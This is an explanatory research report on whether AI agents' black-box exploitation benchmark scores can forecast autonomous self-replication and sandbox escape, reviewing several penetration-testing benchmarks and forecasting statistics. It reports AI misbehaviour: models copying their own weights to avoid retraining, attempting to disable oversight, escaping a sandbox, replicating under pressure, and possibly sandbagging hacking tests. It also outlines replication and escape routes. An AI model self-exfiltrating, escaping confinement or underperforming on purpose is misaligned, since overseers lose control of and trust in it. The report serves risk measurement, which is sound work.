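# Black-Box Exploitation Skill as a Forecasting Signal for AI Autonomy Risk

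## What black-box exploitation and autonomy risk mean

Black-box exploitation means finding and using weaknesses in a computer system by observing how it behaves from the outside, without access to its source code or internal documents. Human security testers have long done this for a living. Some AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to take a series of actions towards a goal, can now do it too. Autonomy risk is the risk that an AI agent acts, spreads or persists outside human control.

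Black-box exploitation skill is relevant to autonomy risk because an agent that can break into unfamiliar machines already has part of what it would need to copy itself onto new ones or escape the environment its operators confined it to. Researchers often test break-in skill, and *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) compares 19 benchmarks for it. Tests of self-copying and escape are scarcer, though these abilities bear more directly on human control, so there is interest in whether results on break-in tests can forecast results on these scarcer ones.

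### Vulnerabilities, exploits and penetration tests

NIST, the US standards institute, defines a vulnerability in its glossary entry *vulnerability* as a weakness in a system, its security procedures or its internal controls that a threat could exploit or trigger. The weakness may be a coding error, a careless setting or a password that nobody changed. *Vulnerability*, an overview by the engineers' association IEEE, notes that harm also requires an actor capable of exploiting the weakness and a path by which the actor can reach it. A remote attacker, however skilled, cannot reach a flaw in a machine with no network connection.

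An exploit is a method or piece of code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Attackers often need more than one. The first may give them only limited access to a machine, a second may raise that access to administrator rights, and a third may let them into a neighbouring machine. Security specialists call a sequence in which each exploit provides the access the next one needs an exploit chain.

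Chains are hard because the risk of failure accumulates with each step. If an agent completes each step 80% of the time and the steps are independent, it will complete a five-step chain about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* likewise reports experimental results showing that competence at individual steps does not necessarily lead to success on a full chain.

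A penetration test is a break-in that the system's owner has asked for. In *CHECK penetration testing*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) compares it to a doctor's health check that finds high blood pressure while there is still time to treat it. The owner's permission separates the test from a crime, but the technical work is much the same, so an AI agent that is good at it can help a defender or an attacker.

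In white-box testing, also called source-available testing, testers have the program's code. Black-box testing assumes no knowledge of the internal structure or implementation of the thing under test, according to NIST's entry *black box testing*. In *Penetration testing*, Jisc, which runs the UK's network for universities and research, explains that black-box testers start with only a web address or an IP address, as an outside attacker would. Jisc warns that this costs far more than white-box testing, since testers usually charge by the day, and that most organisations need only white-box testing.

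Testers spend the extra days working out what is there. A tester with the source code can read how a program handles a given input, while one without it has to send the input, watch what comes back and infer the rest, often without being able to tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) recounts an early experiment by Fang and colleagues in which GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of publicly known flaws when it had a description of each, and 7% when it did not. The figures are dated, and the experiment withheld descriptions of the flaws rather than source code, but they show how much of the work can lie in discovery.

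Researchers score these skills in several kinds of exercise. In a capture-the-flag task, the agent proves success by retrieving a hidden string of text, called the flag. In other tests, the agent must produce an effect on a running system, as in *ProtoArena* (2026), where agents get an interface to the target but no source code. A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines on which an agent can safely try a multi-step attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, describes one in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in which nine flags mark the stages of a single long attack.

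In this report, "black box" refers to the system that the agent is trying to enter. AI researchers also use the term for methods that study a model through its outputs alone.

### What an AI agent is made of

A language model takes in text and produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers wrap it in a harness (AISI calls this a "scaffold"), which is software that gives the model tools and runs it in a loop. The harness passes the model a task. If the model's reply contains a command, the harness runs it, for instance on a command line or in a web browser, and feeds the result back as text. The loop continues until the agent finishes or runs out of budget, usually a set number of tokens. Tokens are the fragments of words that models read and write, and their number is a rough measure of computing effort.

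An exploitation score depends on the harness and token budget as well as the model. In AISI's tests on a set of cyber tasks, the institute's best harness reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that a less polished harness needed. If two models were tested with different harnesses, part of the gap between their scores may come from the harnesses.

A working copy of an agent needs a model as well as a harness. The harness is a fairly small program, while the model consists of weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Running the model, which engineers call serving it, requires loading the weights into the memory of suitable processors and starting inference software, which does the calculations and answers requests.

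In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) used one Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, for their smaller models. The largest, with 122 billion parameters, took two of the newer H100s. Most machines that an intruder might get into lack such hardware. So even after a successful break-in, an agent would have to find suitable hardware, move a very large set of files, install the inference software and get it running. Air and colleagues counted a replication as successful only when the new copy answered requests.

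Whether an agent can copy itself also depends on where its weights are stored. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and an agent built on one may have them on the machine where it is running. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models on their own servers, and customers exchange text with the models through an interface, or API. An agent that reaches its model this way has no weights at hand to copy. When Air and colleagues tested Claude and GPT models, they therefore had the agents install the weights of Qwen, an open-weight model, instead. This measures whether an agent can set up some model on a machine it has broken into. To copy itself, a Claude or GPT agent would first have to steal its own weights, which is a separate and presumably much harder task.

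### Replication, escape and misuse

Autonomous replication means an AI agent sets up a working copy of a model and its software on another machine without human help. AISI's *RepliBench*, a set of tests from 2025, breaks this into four abilities: obtaining the model's weights, deploying onto new computers, acquiring the money or computing power to run there, and keeping that access while avoiding a return to human control.

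A model that cannot do every component task probably cannot replicate, at least on AISI's account of what replication takes. But AISI cautions that a model that passes every task may still fail to put them together. As with exploit chains, the chance of completing all the steps is lower than the chance of completing any one of them.

The concern with replication grew out of worries about oversight. When AISI introduced *RepliBench*, it cited research in which leading models, under certain experimental conditions, tried to disable oversight mechanisms or copy their own weights out of their developers' reach. In one line of this research, by researchers at Anthropic, models did so when training rewarded behaviour that conflicted with their existing values. AISI concluded that independence from human oversight is useful for a wide range of goals, so a model need not have replication as a goal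 to attempt it. On this view, the main obstacle to replication may be a lack of ability rather than motive. That inference relies heavily on artificial set-ups and is open to dispute, but it explains why AISI chose to measure ability.

The harm AISI describes ranges from something like an unusually stubborn spam bot to costly cyberattacks. Replication stands out because it may be difficult to reverse. Air and colleagues explain that nobody can contain a spreading agent at a single point, because every copy has to be disabled.

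An agent escapes when it leaves the computing environment to which its operators meant to confine it, often a sandbox, which is a sealed-off area for running software safely. Escape and replication can each happen without the other. In 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos found and exploited real vulnerabilities and got out of a sandbox, but Air and colleagues note that the incident involved no transfer of weights and no replication. In their own experiments, agents replicated without escaping, by installing models on machines that the researchers had set up for the purpose.

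Human misuse is a third matter, because a criminal who directs an agent to break into a company keeps control of the agent, and the harm comes from the criminal's intentions. Outside experts who spoke to Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about this than about AI systems running wild on their own. However, someone might deliberately release an agent that spreads by itself, like a computer worm, and then lose the ability to call it back. Air and colleagues treat that case separately from replication on an agent's own initiative, although both draw on the same technical skills. A high exploitation score is a concern for defenders against crime whether or not it has any bearing on autonomy.

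None of this yet amounts to loss of control as the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines it, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. An AI copy on a hijacked server that the owner wipes the next morning counts as replication but falls far short of loss of control. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a term with a lower threshold. It defines a "rogue deployment" as a set of agents, of any size or duration, running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

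### Capability, propensity and opportunity

Whether a teenager takes the family car without permission depends on whether they can drive, whether they are willing to take it without asking, and whether they can get the keys. A driving test tests only the first of these. The result is useful to parents, but they cannot work out from it how often the car will go missing.

In Bengio and colleagues' analysis, loss of control requires capability, propensity and opportunity. The AI system must be able to cause it, tend to try, and be in surroundings that allow it. METR uses the corresponding terms means, motive and opportunity, and counts a company's safeguards under opportunity.

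Opportunity varies widely between deployments. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, an agent with access to cloud computing could create new computing resources or move weights out, while a customer-service chatbot could do neither. They consider the importance of the systems an agent touches, the channels through which it can act, and its permissions.

Exploitation benchmarks measure capability, and replication experiments mostly do too. Air and colleagues, for example, instruct the agent to replicate and exclude runs with refusals when calculating success rates. A refusal is evidence about propensity, which they were not trying to measure.

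Exploitation skill can itself create opportunities. An agent that can find an unknown weakness in its sandbox, for example, has options that its operators never meant to grant.

### The question in testable form

A leading indicator is a measurement that changes before the outcome it is used to predict. Building permits, for example, rise some months before the number of finished houses does. AI safety researchers would like a similar indicator for AI risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends tracking precursor capabilities to make assessments of loss-of-control risk more concrete. It singles out systems with frontier cyber-offence skill, such as Claude Mythos, for continuous monitoring, in case they could power fully autonomous agents. The recommendation is sensible, but it relies on an assumed link between cyber-offence skill and autonomy,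 and the paper does not measure how strong that link is.

To measure it, suppose a forecaster wants to predict *R*, the share of attempts in which a new model will set up a working copy in some standard test. The forecaster already has some information, *X*. This might include the model's release date, its results on general tests and its time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate (often 50%). Now add *B*, the model's score on a black-box exploitation test. What counts is the improvement in the forecast, checked on models that the forecaster did not use to build it:

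gain = error of the forecast from *X* alone − error of the forecast from *X* and *B* together

A plain correlation between *B* and *R* would be much weaker evidence. Newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, so almost any two scores will rise together. Among schoolchildren, shoe size predicts vocabulary because both grow with age, but it adds almost nothing once you know a child's age. Similarly, *B* has to improve the forecast of *R* beyond what a model's general capability already predicts. It also has to come from a test on which models still score differently. Once most strong models score near the maximum (saturation), *B* is almost the same for all of them and cannot improve the forecast.

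The other half of the question concerns time. Fix a level of exploitation skill and a level of replication ability, and note the dates on which some model first reaches each:

warning time = date of reaching the replication level − date of reaching the exploitation level

If one model passed the first threshold in March and another passed the second in November, the warning time would be eight months. If the same model passed both on its release, there would be no warning, even if the two measures were perfectly correlated. The forecaster has to choose the thresholds beforehand, because anyone with enough freedom to move them afterwards could find a lead in almost any pair of curves. If evaluators publish a score six months after the test, the warning is also six months shorter.

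The same two calculations apply to escape if *R* is replaced by the share of attempts in which an agent gets out of a test environment. Real escapes are harder to forecast than success in such a test because they also depend on how tightly operators confine their agents and on what the agents tend to try. An exploitation score could therefore predict the ability to escape quite well and still be a poor guide to how many escapes occur in a given year.

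## Why exploitation skill might or might not predict replication and escape

An exploitation score could forecast replication for two reasons. Breaking into machines may be one of the steps by which an agent replicates, so improving at it would directly help the agent replicate. Or the same general ability may produce both skills, and they would improve together without either contributing to the other.

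Suppose a company trains a model narrowly on security tasks, and the model's exploitation score jumps while its other scores stay the same. If breaking into systems is an important part of replication, the model has probably become better at replicating too. If the two skills merely share a cause, it probably hasn't, and a forecaster would be wrong to raise an alarm.

### Breaking in as a component

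Exploitation could help with all four of the abilities that AISI tests in *RepliBench* (resources, weights, deployment and persistence), though by very different amounts.

An agent that can break into machines might obtain resources by stealing computing power or by using its skill to earn money, sometimes in ways that look legitimate. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, describes a hypothetical runaway agent that pays for extra computing power with bug bounties, the rewards that companies offer for reporting vulnerabilities. But an agent could also earn money from freelance programming, which requires no exploits. It might then have trouble spending the money. In AISI's tests, models could start up machines at cloud providers but struggled with know-your-customer checks. These checks require proof of identity, so skill at finding software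 flaws is not much help with them.

Exploitation seems to matter most for obtaining weights that a developer keeps secret. AISI found that models could extract weights under simple security set-ups, but this is weak evidence of how they would perform against a leading company's defences.

After a model breaks into a system, it still has to deploy a copy of itself, which is mostly systems engineering. Air and colleagues therefore split the ability to replicate into hacking and copying. Some of the models they tested broke in on every attempt but rarely produced a working copy.

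Persistence has more in common with hacking, since human intruders also want to keep the access they gain. But it also takes a lot of routine administration, such as keeping a service running for weeks and noticing when it stops. The models AISI tested struggled to set up robust, persistent deployments. METR concluded that the agents leading developers were using internally in February and March 2026 could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust.

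How strong the component argument looks depends partly on the definition of replication. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) uses a broader concept, "autonomous replication and adaptation". An agent has this ability to the extent that it can make money, buy computing power, install its own weights and harness on new systems, and change strategy when one fails. The definition deliberately excludes stealing weights and escaping a developer's control, so that the threshold would still be informative if somebody else had leaked the weights. Under this definition, exploitation is just one of several ways an agent could make money.

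Air and colleagues, by contrast, require the agent to hack its target. In their experiment, a failed break-in is automatically a failed replication, so some correlation between exploitation skill and replication is built in. Exploitation scores might be much worse at predicting replication on a rented server.

The component argument is stronger for escape. Escaping a sandbox usually means finding a weakness in its software or settings, often without seeing the source code, which is close to the definition of black-box exploitation. However, an agent may need hardly any skill to escape if the sandbox's operators have left a network connection open or granted overly broad permissions.

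### A common cause

An agent that attacks an unfamiliar system has to explore it, keep track of what it has tried, recognise dead ends and recover from its mistakes. Setting up an inference server on an unfamiliar machine requires similar skills, as does almost any long autonomous task. If models are getting better at these skills, exploitation and replication scores will rise together, even if no agent ever replicates by breaking into a system.

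Correlations among other benchmarks make a common cause plausible. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 model configurations (each a model at a particular effort setting) with scores on the same twelve benchmarks, and found that every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated. The first principal component, which is the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models, accounted for 79.4% of that variation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reported 90% in a similar analysis of 19 models on five benchmarks. None of these benchmarks tests exploitation, but it would be surprising if exploitation were an exception.

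Much of this common factor is progress over time. In Zhu's data, a model's release date accounts for about half of the variation in the leading factor (R² = 0.505). A forecaster who knows when a model came out therefore already has much of the information a typical benchmark score would provide.

Specific skills can improve predictions slightly beyond what general ability provides. Zhu hid each of four benchmarks of professional and agentic work in turn and predicted its scores from the remaining eleven benchmarks, first with one general factor and then with three. Using three factors reduced the mean squared error by 0.037, on a scale where each benchmark has a variance of 1. The gain is small, and it reversed when Zhu switched from linear to tree-based prediction methods. An exploitation score would need to improve on general ability in the same way to be worth having.

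*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models on a single capability scale, also finds that one number predicts most scores well, with exceptions for specialised models. It cites an analysis by Burnham that found a second component, "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. This matters because exploitation and replication both consist largely of work with code and command lines, so success at both may come from skill at this sort of work rather than from general ability. If so, an ordinary test of coding agents might forecast replication about as well as an exploitation test would, and be safer to run.

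*A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) shows how to separate these possibilities, using twelve tests of abilities relevant to acting in the physical world. General capability accounted for roughly half of the agreement between the tests, and some pairs that had looked closely related had little else in common. Researchers could run the same analysis on exploitation and replication, but they would need scores on both for many models. Air and colleagues tested ten, all from the Qwen, Claude and GPT families. With so few models, even a real link beyond general ability would be hard to tell from noise.

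### Not enough, and not always needed

An AI agent may be excellent at hacking and still be unable to replicate. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding servers that are reachable, exploitable and equipped with suitable processors, since there are still few such servers on the open internet. Their experiment did not test this because they gave their agents the target's address.

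Outside experts told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably generate a lot of suspicious traffic. Jeff Watkins, of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, said in May 2026 that self-replication by a model as powerful as Claude Mythos was not currently feasible because of the resources it would need. Air and colleagues are less reassured. They point out that transfers of this size are routine where companies run AI models, that small open-weight models are improving quickly, and that a capable agent might install a smaller model in place of its own. These replies are reasonable, but they concern hardware, model size and monitoring, and one could not tell from a higher exploitation score whether any of those obstacles had shrunk.

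A separate question is whether replication and escape require exploitation skill. Governance researchers have proposed tracking precursory capabilities, which *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) describes as smaller components indispensable to a larger capability. In its example, an AI system must be able to reason that other people can affect it before it can reason about the need to undermine their oversight. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) calls these "but for" skills, because the action is impossible without them.

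Replication in general doesn't require exploitation, because an agent can get everything a replica needs in other ways. An agent with money can rent a server, and one that works as a company's system administrator may already have access to hundreds. Air and colleagues describe an experiment by Pan and colleagues in which an open-weight model with direct access to the target machine replicated in 70% of attempts. Weights can be just as easy to get. Some of Air and colleagues' agents, most often those running on Claude Opus 4.6, downloaded the weights they needed from a public website instead of copying them from the machine they started on, without anyone suggesting it.

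Exploitation skill is much closer to being necessary for some specific routes than for replication as a whole. An outsider cannot take secret weights from a well-defended server without some way through the defences, and an agent in a properly sealed sandbox cannot leave without finding a flaw. A low score is therefore more reassuring about these routes.

### Ability, inclination and the case for a bound

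An agent with either skill won't necessarily use it. Air and colleagues describe an experiment in which Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then exfiltrated its own weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. Its technical skill can hardly have changed that much between the two conditions, so nearly all of the difference must come from inclination.

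Models can also become better at self-replication without visibly becoming more inclined to attempt it. According to Air and colleagues, AISI's measure of self-replication capability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, yet the institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations. But they also cite a study by Zhang and colleagues in which more than half of the tested models tried to replicate when put under operational pressure and given access to a cluster of machines. Results depend heavily on the situation researchers construct.

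The usual reply, which has considerable merit, is that ability is worth measuring because inclination is so hard to measure, and an agent that cannot replicate will not do so even if it wants to. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) accepts that estimating the likelihood of harm requires assessing a system's propensities, but calls the science of evaluating them nascent. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, are more pessimistic and write that even theoretical approaches are lacking. Researchers can set up "honeypots", situations in which a model could misbehave apparently unobserved, but good behaviour there proves little, because the model may have recognised the test.

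However, such a bound has to rest on something an agent needs in order to replicate, and ideally on something easier than replication. Kinniment and colleagues chose their twelve tasks on this principle, including one to install an open-weight model on a rented server. They were fairly confident that an agent capable of replicating and adapting under messy real-world conditions could do most or all of the tasks, so failure on many of them was evidence that an agent lacked that capability. A difficult black-box exploitation test is poorly suited to setting such a bound, because a model could fail it and still replicate by renting a server.

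Barnett and Thiergart argue more generally that a success shows conclusively that a model can do something, but a failure may only show that the evaluators did not get the best out of it. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflow flaws (a common kind of memory error) in a security benchmark. With a better harness, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. The model and results are old, but the lesson about harnesses still applies. The problem is worse for autonomy than for misuse, where evaluators only need to find the abilities that human attackers could bring out. A misaligned model might use abilities that no human had discovered, or deliberately do badly on a hacking test.

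Failures carry some information. A model that fails after months of serious effort by skilled evaluators is less likely to have the ability than one that fails after an afternoon. But the upper limit that failures place on ability is weaker than it sounds, and it no longer applies once models pass. METR's findings suggest that the best agents have already reached this point for small rogue deployments. For those agents, reassurance has to come from their inclinations and from safeguards.

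### What a good indicator needs

An exploitation test can be a useful indicator without being a bound, but it has to distinguish between models near the skill level at which replication becomes feasible. Saturation often prevents this. Zhu cites a review by Akhtar and colleagues that found nearly half of sixty benchmarks were saturated, and that older benchmarks were more likely to be. Evaluators can replace a saturated test with a harder one, but to keep a continuous record they then have to work out how the new scores relate to the old ones.

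The test also needs to give enough warning, and Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways it could fail to do so. The gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability may be shorter than the time between evaluations, so that both appear before the next one. Or there may be no gap, which could happen if a third factor produces both abilities at once. This possibility is a problem for anyone who relies on the common-cause argument, because the mechanism that makes the two scores correlate could also remove the warning. For example, a better harness might suddenly improve both exploitation and replication.

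Forecasting exploitation skill itself, to get earlier warning, adds uncertainty. In February 2025, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* estimated when AI agents would reach 90% on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks. The central estimate was December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. If exploitation skill appears only a few months before replication ability, that lead is much shorter than the three-year interval.

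False alarms matter because precautions are expensive and because people stop responding to an alarm that is repeatedly wrong. They are also more common than people expect when the ability being tested for is rare. The following example and its numbers are invented.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models can replicate under some standard conditions, so a randomly chosen model has a 10% chance of being able to. An easy exploitation test is passed by 95% of the models that can replicate and 90% of those that cannot. On a more selective test, the pass rates are 80% and 20%.

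| Invented test | Passes among the 100 that can replicate | Passes among the 900 that cannot | Chance that a model that passes can replicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95 | 810 | 95 / 905 ≈ 10.5% |
| Selective | 80 | 180 | 80 / 260 ≈ 31% |

The easy test catches more of the dangerous models, yet a pass barely changes the forecast. What counts is the ratio of the two pass rates, known as the likelihood ratio:

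odds after a pass = odds before × (pass rate among models that can replicate ÷ pass rate among models that cannot)

Before either test, the odds that a model can replicate are 1 to 9. Passing the easy test multiplies those odds by 95/90, or about 1.06, and passing the selective test multiplies them by 4. The easy test's 95% pass rate among models that can replicate is almost worthless as evidence, because 90% of the other models also pass. Even on the selective test, most of the models that pass cannot replicate (180 of 260).

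Failing the selective test lowers the chance that a model can replicate from 10% to 2.7% (20 of the 740 models that fail), assuming the evaluators get the models to perform at their best. If a poor harness reduces the pass rates to 30% for models that can replicate and 5% for those that can't, 925 models fail and 70 of them can replicate, so failing lowers the chance only to 7.6%. A low score is therefore weaker evidence that a model can't replicate when the testing is poor.

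The example so far ignores everything else the forecaster knows. Suppose a test of general capability has already raised the forecast from 10% to 31%. Among models with similar general scores, the selective exploitation test may be much worse at distinguishing models that can replicate from those that cannot, because general capability accounted for most of the difference in pass rates. If 80% of the models that can replicate pass and 70% of those that cannot also pass, a pass raises the forecast from 31% to about 34%. A forecaster who overlooked the overlap between the tests and multiplied the odds by 4 again would arrive at 64%.

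## Exploitation benchmarks with and without source code

Many of the best-known exploitation scores come from tests that give agents the target's source code and a description of the flaw to exploit. An agent trying to break into a stranger's server would usually have neither. A forecaster therefore needs to check what information and tools the agents had before using an exploitation score as *B*.

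### Tests in which agents see the code

CyberGym covers 1,507 known vulnerabilities in 188 software projects. Agents get the unpatched code and a short description of the flaw, and have to write an input that triggers it. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) object that an agent usually passes as soon as the program crashes. A crash shows that the agent has reached the flaw, but an intruder needs control of the program, and most of the difficulty lies in getting from a crash to control.

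Their own benchmark grades that part of the work. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and many other programs, and divides exploitation into 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. Agents get the source code, a description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, while V8's usual defences stay on. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, ran code of its choice on 18 of the 41 flaws. Of the eight publicly available models, only GPT-5.5 did so, on one flaw and only with OpenAI's own harness. The eight models routinely reached the faulty code and triggered crashes, so a test that stopped at crashes would have missed most of the difference between them and Mythos Preview.

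*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is broader, with 898 tasks: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Agents get the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. They have two hours to turn that input into a working attack and retrieve a flag. A second AI agent then reads the record of the run to check that the attack used the assigned flaw.

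Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks (17%), GPT-5.5 solved 120 (13%) and GPT-5.4 solved 54. None of the other four models solved more than 15. The researchers switched off standard defences for these runs. When they switched them back on and reran the successful tasks, Mythos Preview solved 45 and GPT-5.5 solved 21.

Mythos Preview also captured 69 of its 226 flags without using the assigned flaw, and GPT-5.5 captured 90 of its 210 that way. Wang and colleagues don't count these as successes because they want to compare models on the same flaw. These captures are arguably more interesting for autonomy risk, since in many of these runs the agents found their own way in. But the agents could read the source code, and they may have remembered published flaws in old versions of the software.

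The kernel tasks are the ones in these benchmarks that most resemble escape. The agent's program starts inside a sandbox and can reach the flag only by getting out. GPT-5.5 did this on 22 of 193 tasks and Mythos Preview on 12, while no other model succeeded on more than one. With defences back on, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 8 and Mythos Preview on 3. Access to the source code hardly makes these tasks less realistic, because Linux is open source and an agent in a Linux-based sandbox might know its code anyway. The description and the triggering input are a bigger help, since a confined agent would have to find a flaw itself or depend on its operators having left a known one unpatched. Still, for some kinds of escape, a source-available score may be a better guide than a black-box one.

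Both studies date from May 2026, and the leading companies have released stronger models since, so these scores probably understate what current models can do. They may also understate what Mythos Preview could do at the time. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours per task, it kept solving additional tasks well after the first two hours. A model can also score low because it stops early. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 tasks, while the older Opus 4.6 solved 15, and Opus 4.7 often stopped because it had concluded that the flaw was not exploitable.

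### Tests in which agents get only an address

*The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models under conditions closer to a real break-in. Each agent received a server's IP address and an instruction to obtain a shell, a command line for controlling the machine. It received no source code, list of running programs or hint about the flaw.

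The researchers built 300 servers, ten around each of 30 publicly known flaws from 2015 to 2025. Every flaw was in free, open-source software and allowed an outsider to run code on the machine. Half of the servers ran the vulnerable program alongside one program with no known flaws, and the other half ran it alongside three. Agents had scanning tools and Metasploit, a public collection of ready-made exploits. They had three attempts at each server, each limited to 40 minutes or 40 steps, and passed if any attempt produced a working shell. The researchers checked for the shell themselves, so an agent could not pass just by claiming success.

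Success rates ran from 12.0% to 69.3% on the servers with one secure program and from 10.7% to 68.7% on those with three. The models fell into fairly distinct groups:

| Success rate, one secure program | Models |
|---|---|
| 68–69% | Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 4.5 |
| 40–53% | Kimi K2 Thinking, GPT-5.2, GLM-4.7, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3.1, Doubao Seed 1.6, Doubao Seed 1.8, GPT-5.1, ERNIE 5.0 |
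| 21–36% | HY 2.0 Think, Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-235B, MiniMax M2, MiniMax M2.1 |
| 12–18% | DeepSeek-Coder-V2, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5-72B |

The three models at the bottom are the only ones from 2024. Adding secure programs to the servers lowered average success only slightly, from about 39% to 36%. Picking out one vulnerable program among four is apparently not hard for these agents, although a company network may contain thousands of programs.

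An agent needed only one success in three attempts to pass, so these rates are higher than its chance of success on a single attempt. If that chance were the same for every server, a pass rate of 69.3% would correspond to about 33% per attempt, since 1 − (1 − 0.325)³ ≈ 0.69. Some servers are harder than others, so the true per-attempt rate lies somewhere between 33% and 69%. The effective sample is also smaller than 300 servers, because ten servers share each flaw and an agent that cannot exploit it will probably fail on all ten.

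Luo and colleagues found that more generally capable models succeeded more often. For the 14 models with a score on LiveBench, a broad test of ability, the correlation was 0.89 on the simpler servers and 0.83 on the others. A straight-line forecast from the LiveBench score therefore accounts for 78% and 69% of the variation, the squares of the unrounded correlations. A forecaster who already knows a model's general capability would learn rather little from its exploitation score. The remaining variation includes chance and missing tools as well as any specific talent for breaking in. However, the sample mixes models released up to eighteen months apart, and the remaining differences might be more useful among models of similar strength.

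The results also depended on Metasploit. The researchers attribute 46% of failures to inadequate tools, for instance when Metasploit had no exploit for the flaw, and 42% to agents misusing the tools they had. So the agents were mostly recognising a program, choosing a suitable exploit and setting it up correctly. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did this even for a flaw that became public after its training data ended. An agent that only needs to copy itself to any badly maintained server might need no more skill than this. But the test is a poor guide to whether an agent could find an unknown flaw in a sandbox.

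Autonomous agents did far worse on *PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 346 tasks in 12 simulated web environments, first released in December 2025. Two fully autonomous systems, PentestAgent and VulnBot, completed 3% and 6% of the end-to-end tests. PentestGPT, which began as an assistant for human testers, completed 31% in an automated version and 39% when a person carried out its instructions.

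The age of the models accounts for part of the gap between these two studies. Yang and colleagues tested nine models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7, all older than the two leaders in the 19-model study. But even the 2024 models in that study got into 11–18% of servers, so the tasks must have differed in difficulty too. Some of the *PentestEval* environments require four steps in sequence, and one contains 94 separate weaknesses to sort through. When the researchers tested stages separately, models averaged only about 0.25 on choosing what to attack next and on writing the exploit, which agents with Metasploit can often skip. The harness probably mattered too, since the automated version of PentestGPT succeeded at least five times as often as the other two systems.

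Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Assistant to Agent*, gave agents no source code but did tell them which known flaw to exploit. They ran three systems with two models each on 20 tasks, three times per task. Only 69 of the 360 runs (19%) succeeded. The best combination, PentestAgent with GPT-5.1, solved half the tasks within three attempts and succeeded in 32% of its runs.

GPT-5.1 appears in both this study and the 19-model study, which allows a rough comparison. With three attempts per target, it solved 35–50% of the tasks when Yu and colleagues named the flaw, depending on the harness, and 43% of the simpler servers when Luo and colleagues did not. Because the targets were different, naming the flaw may still help, but it evidently does not make exploitation easy. A collection of working exploits may help an agent more than being told what to look for.

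Yu and colleagues also found that upgrading the model from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.1 doubled PentestAgent's success rate within three attempts, from 25% to 50%, but another system, EnIGMA, stayed at 45% after the same upgrade. Someone tracking only EnIGMA would have concluded that exploitation skill had stalled.

Specialised harnesses are often no better than general ones. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li et al., 2026) compared 13 open-source penetration-testing systems with two ordinary coding agents on black-box challenges. With only short, simple prompts, the coding agents outscored most of the specialised systems, which fits the common-cause explanation.

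The main tests compare as follows.

| Test | Source code | Information about the flaw | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Yes | Description | Triggering the flaw, usually with a crash |
| Lee and Brumley: ExploitBench | Yes | Description and patch | Up to 16 capabilities, ending in running any code |
| Wang and colleagues: ExploitGym | Yes | Description and triggering input | Flag retrieved through the assigned flaw |
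| Yu and colleagues | No | Name of the flaw | Required evidence, checked by hand |
| Yang and colleagues: PentestEval, end-to-end | No | None | Control of the target |
| Luo and colleagues | No | None | Working shell on the target |

### What agents lose without the code

The failures in these studies give some idea of whether the hardest part of working without source code is discovering what is there, choosing which leads to pursue, or interpreting the target's replies.

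Yu and colleagues sorted 291 failed runs by the stage at which the agent failed. Only 6% failed at finding the target program, while 39% failed at confirming where on the target the agent could reach the flaw and 35% at triggering it. In 81% of the failed runs, the agent was at some point unable to turn its knowledge of the flaw into a working procedure. Peng and colleagues likewise found that in about 57% of runs in their tests of known flaws, the agent identified the right flaw but failed to build a working exploit for it.

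Choosing among leads includes knowing when to abandon one. In two thirds of the failed runs that Yu and colleagues examined, the agent repeated something that had already failed in the same run. Such errors are especially damaging when an attack has several steps. Peng and colleagues found that only 17% of runs completed the whole chain on a challenge that required agents to combine flaws.

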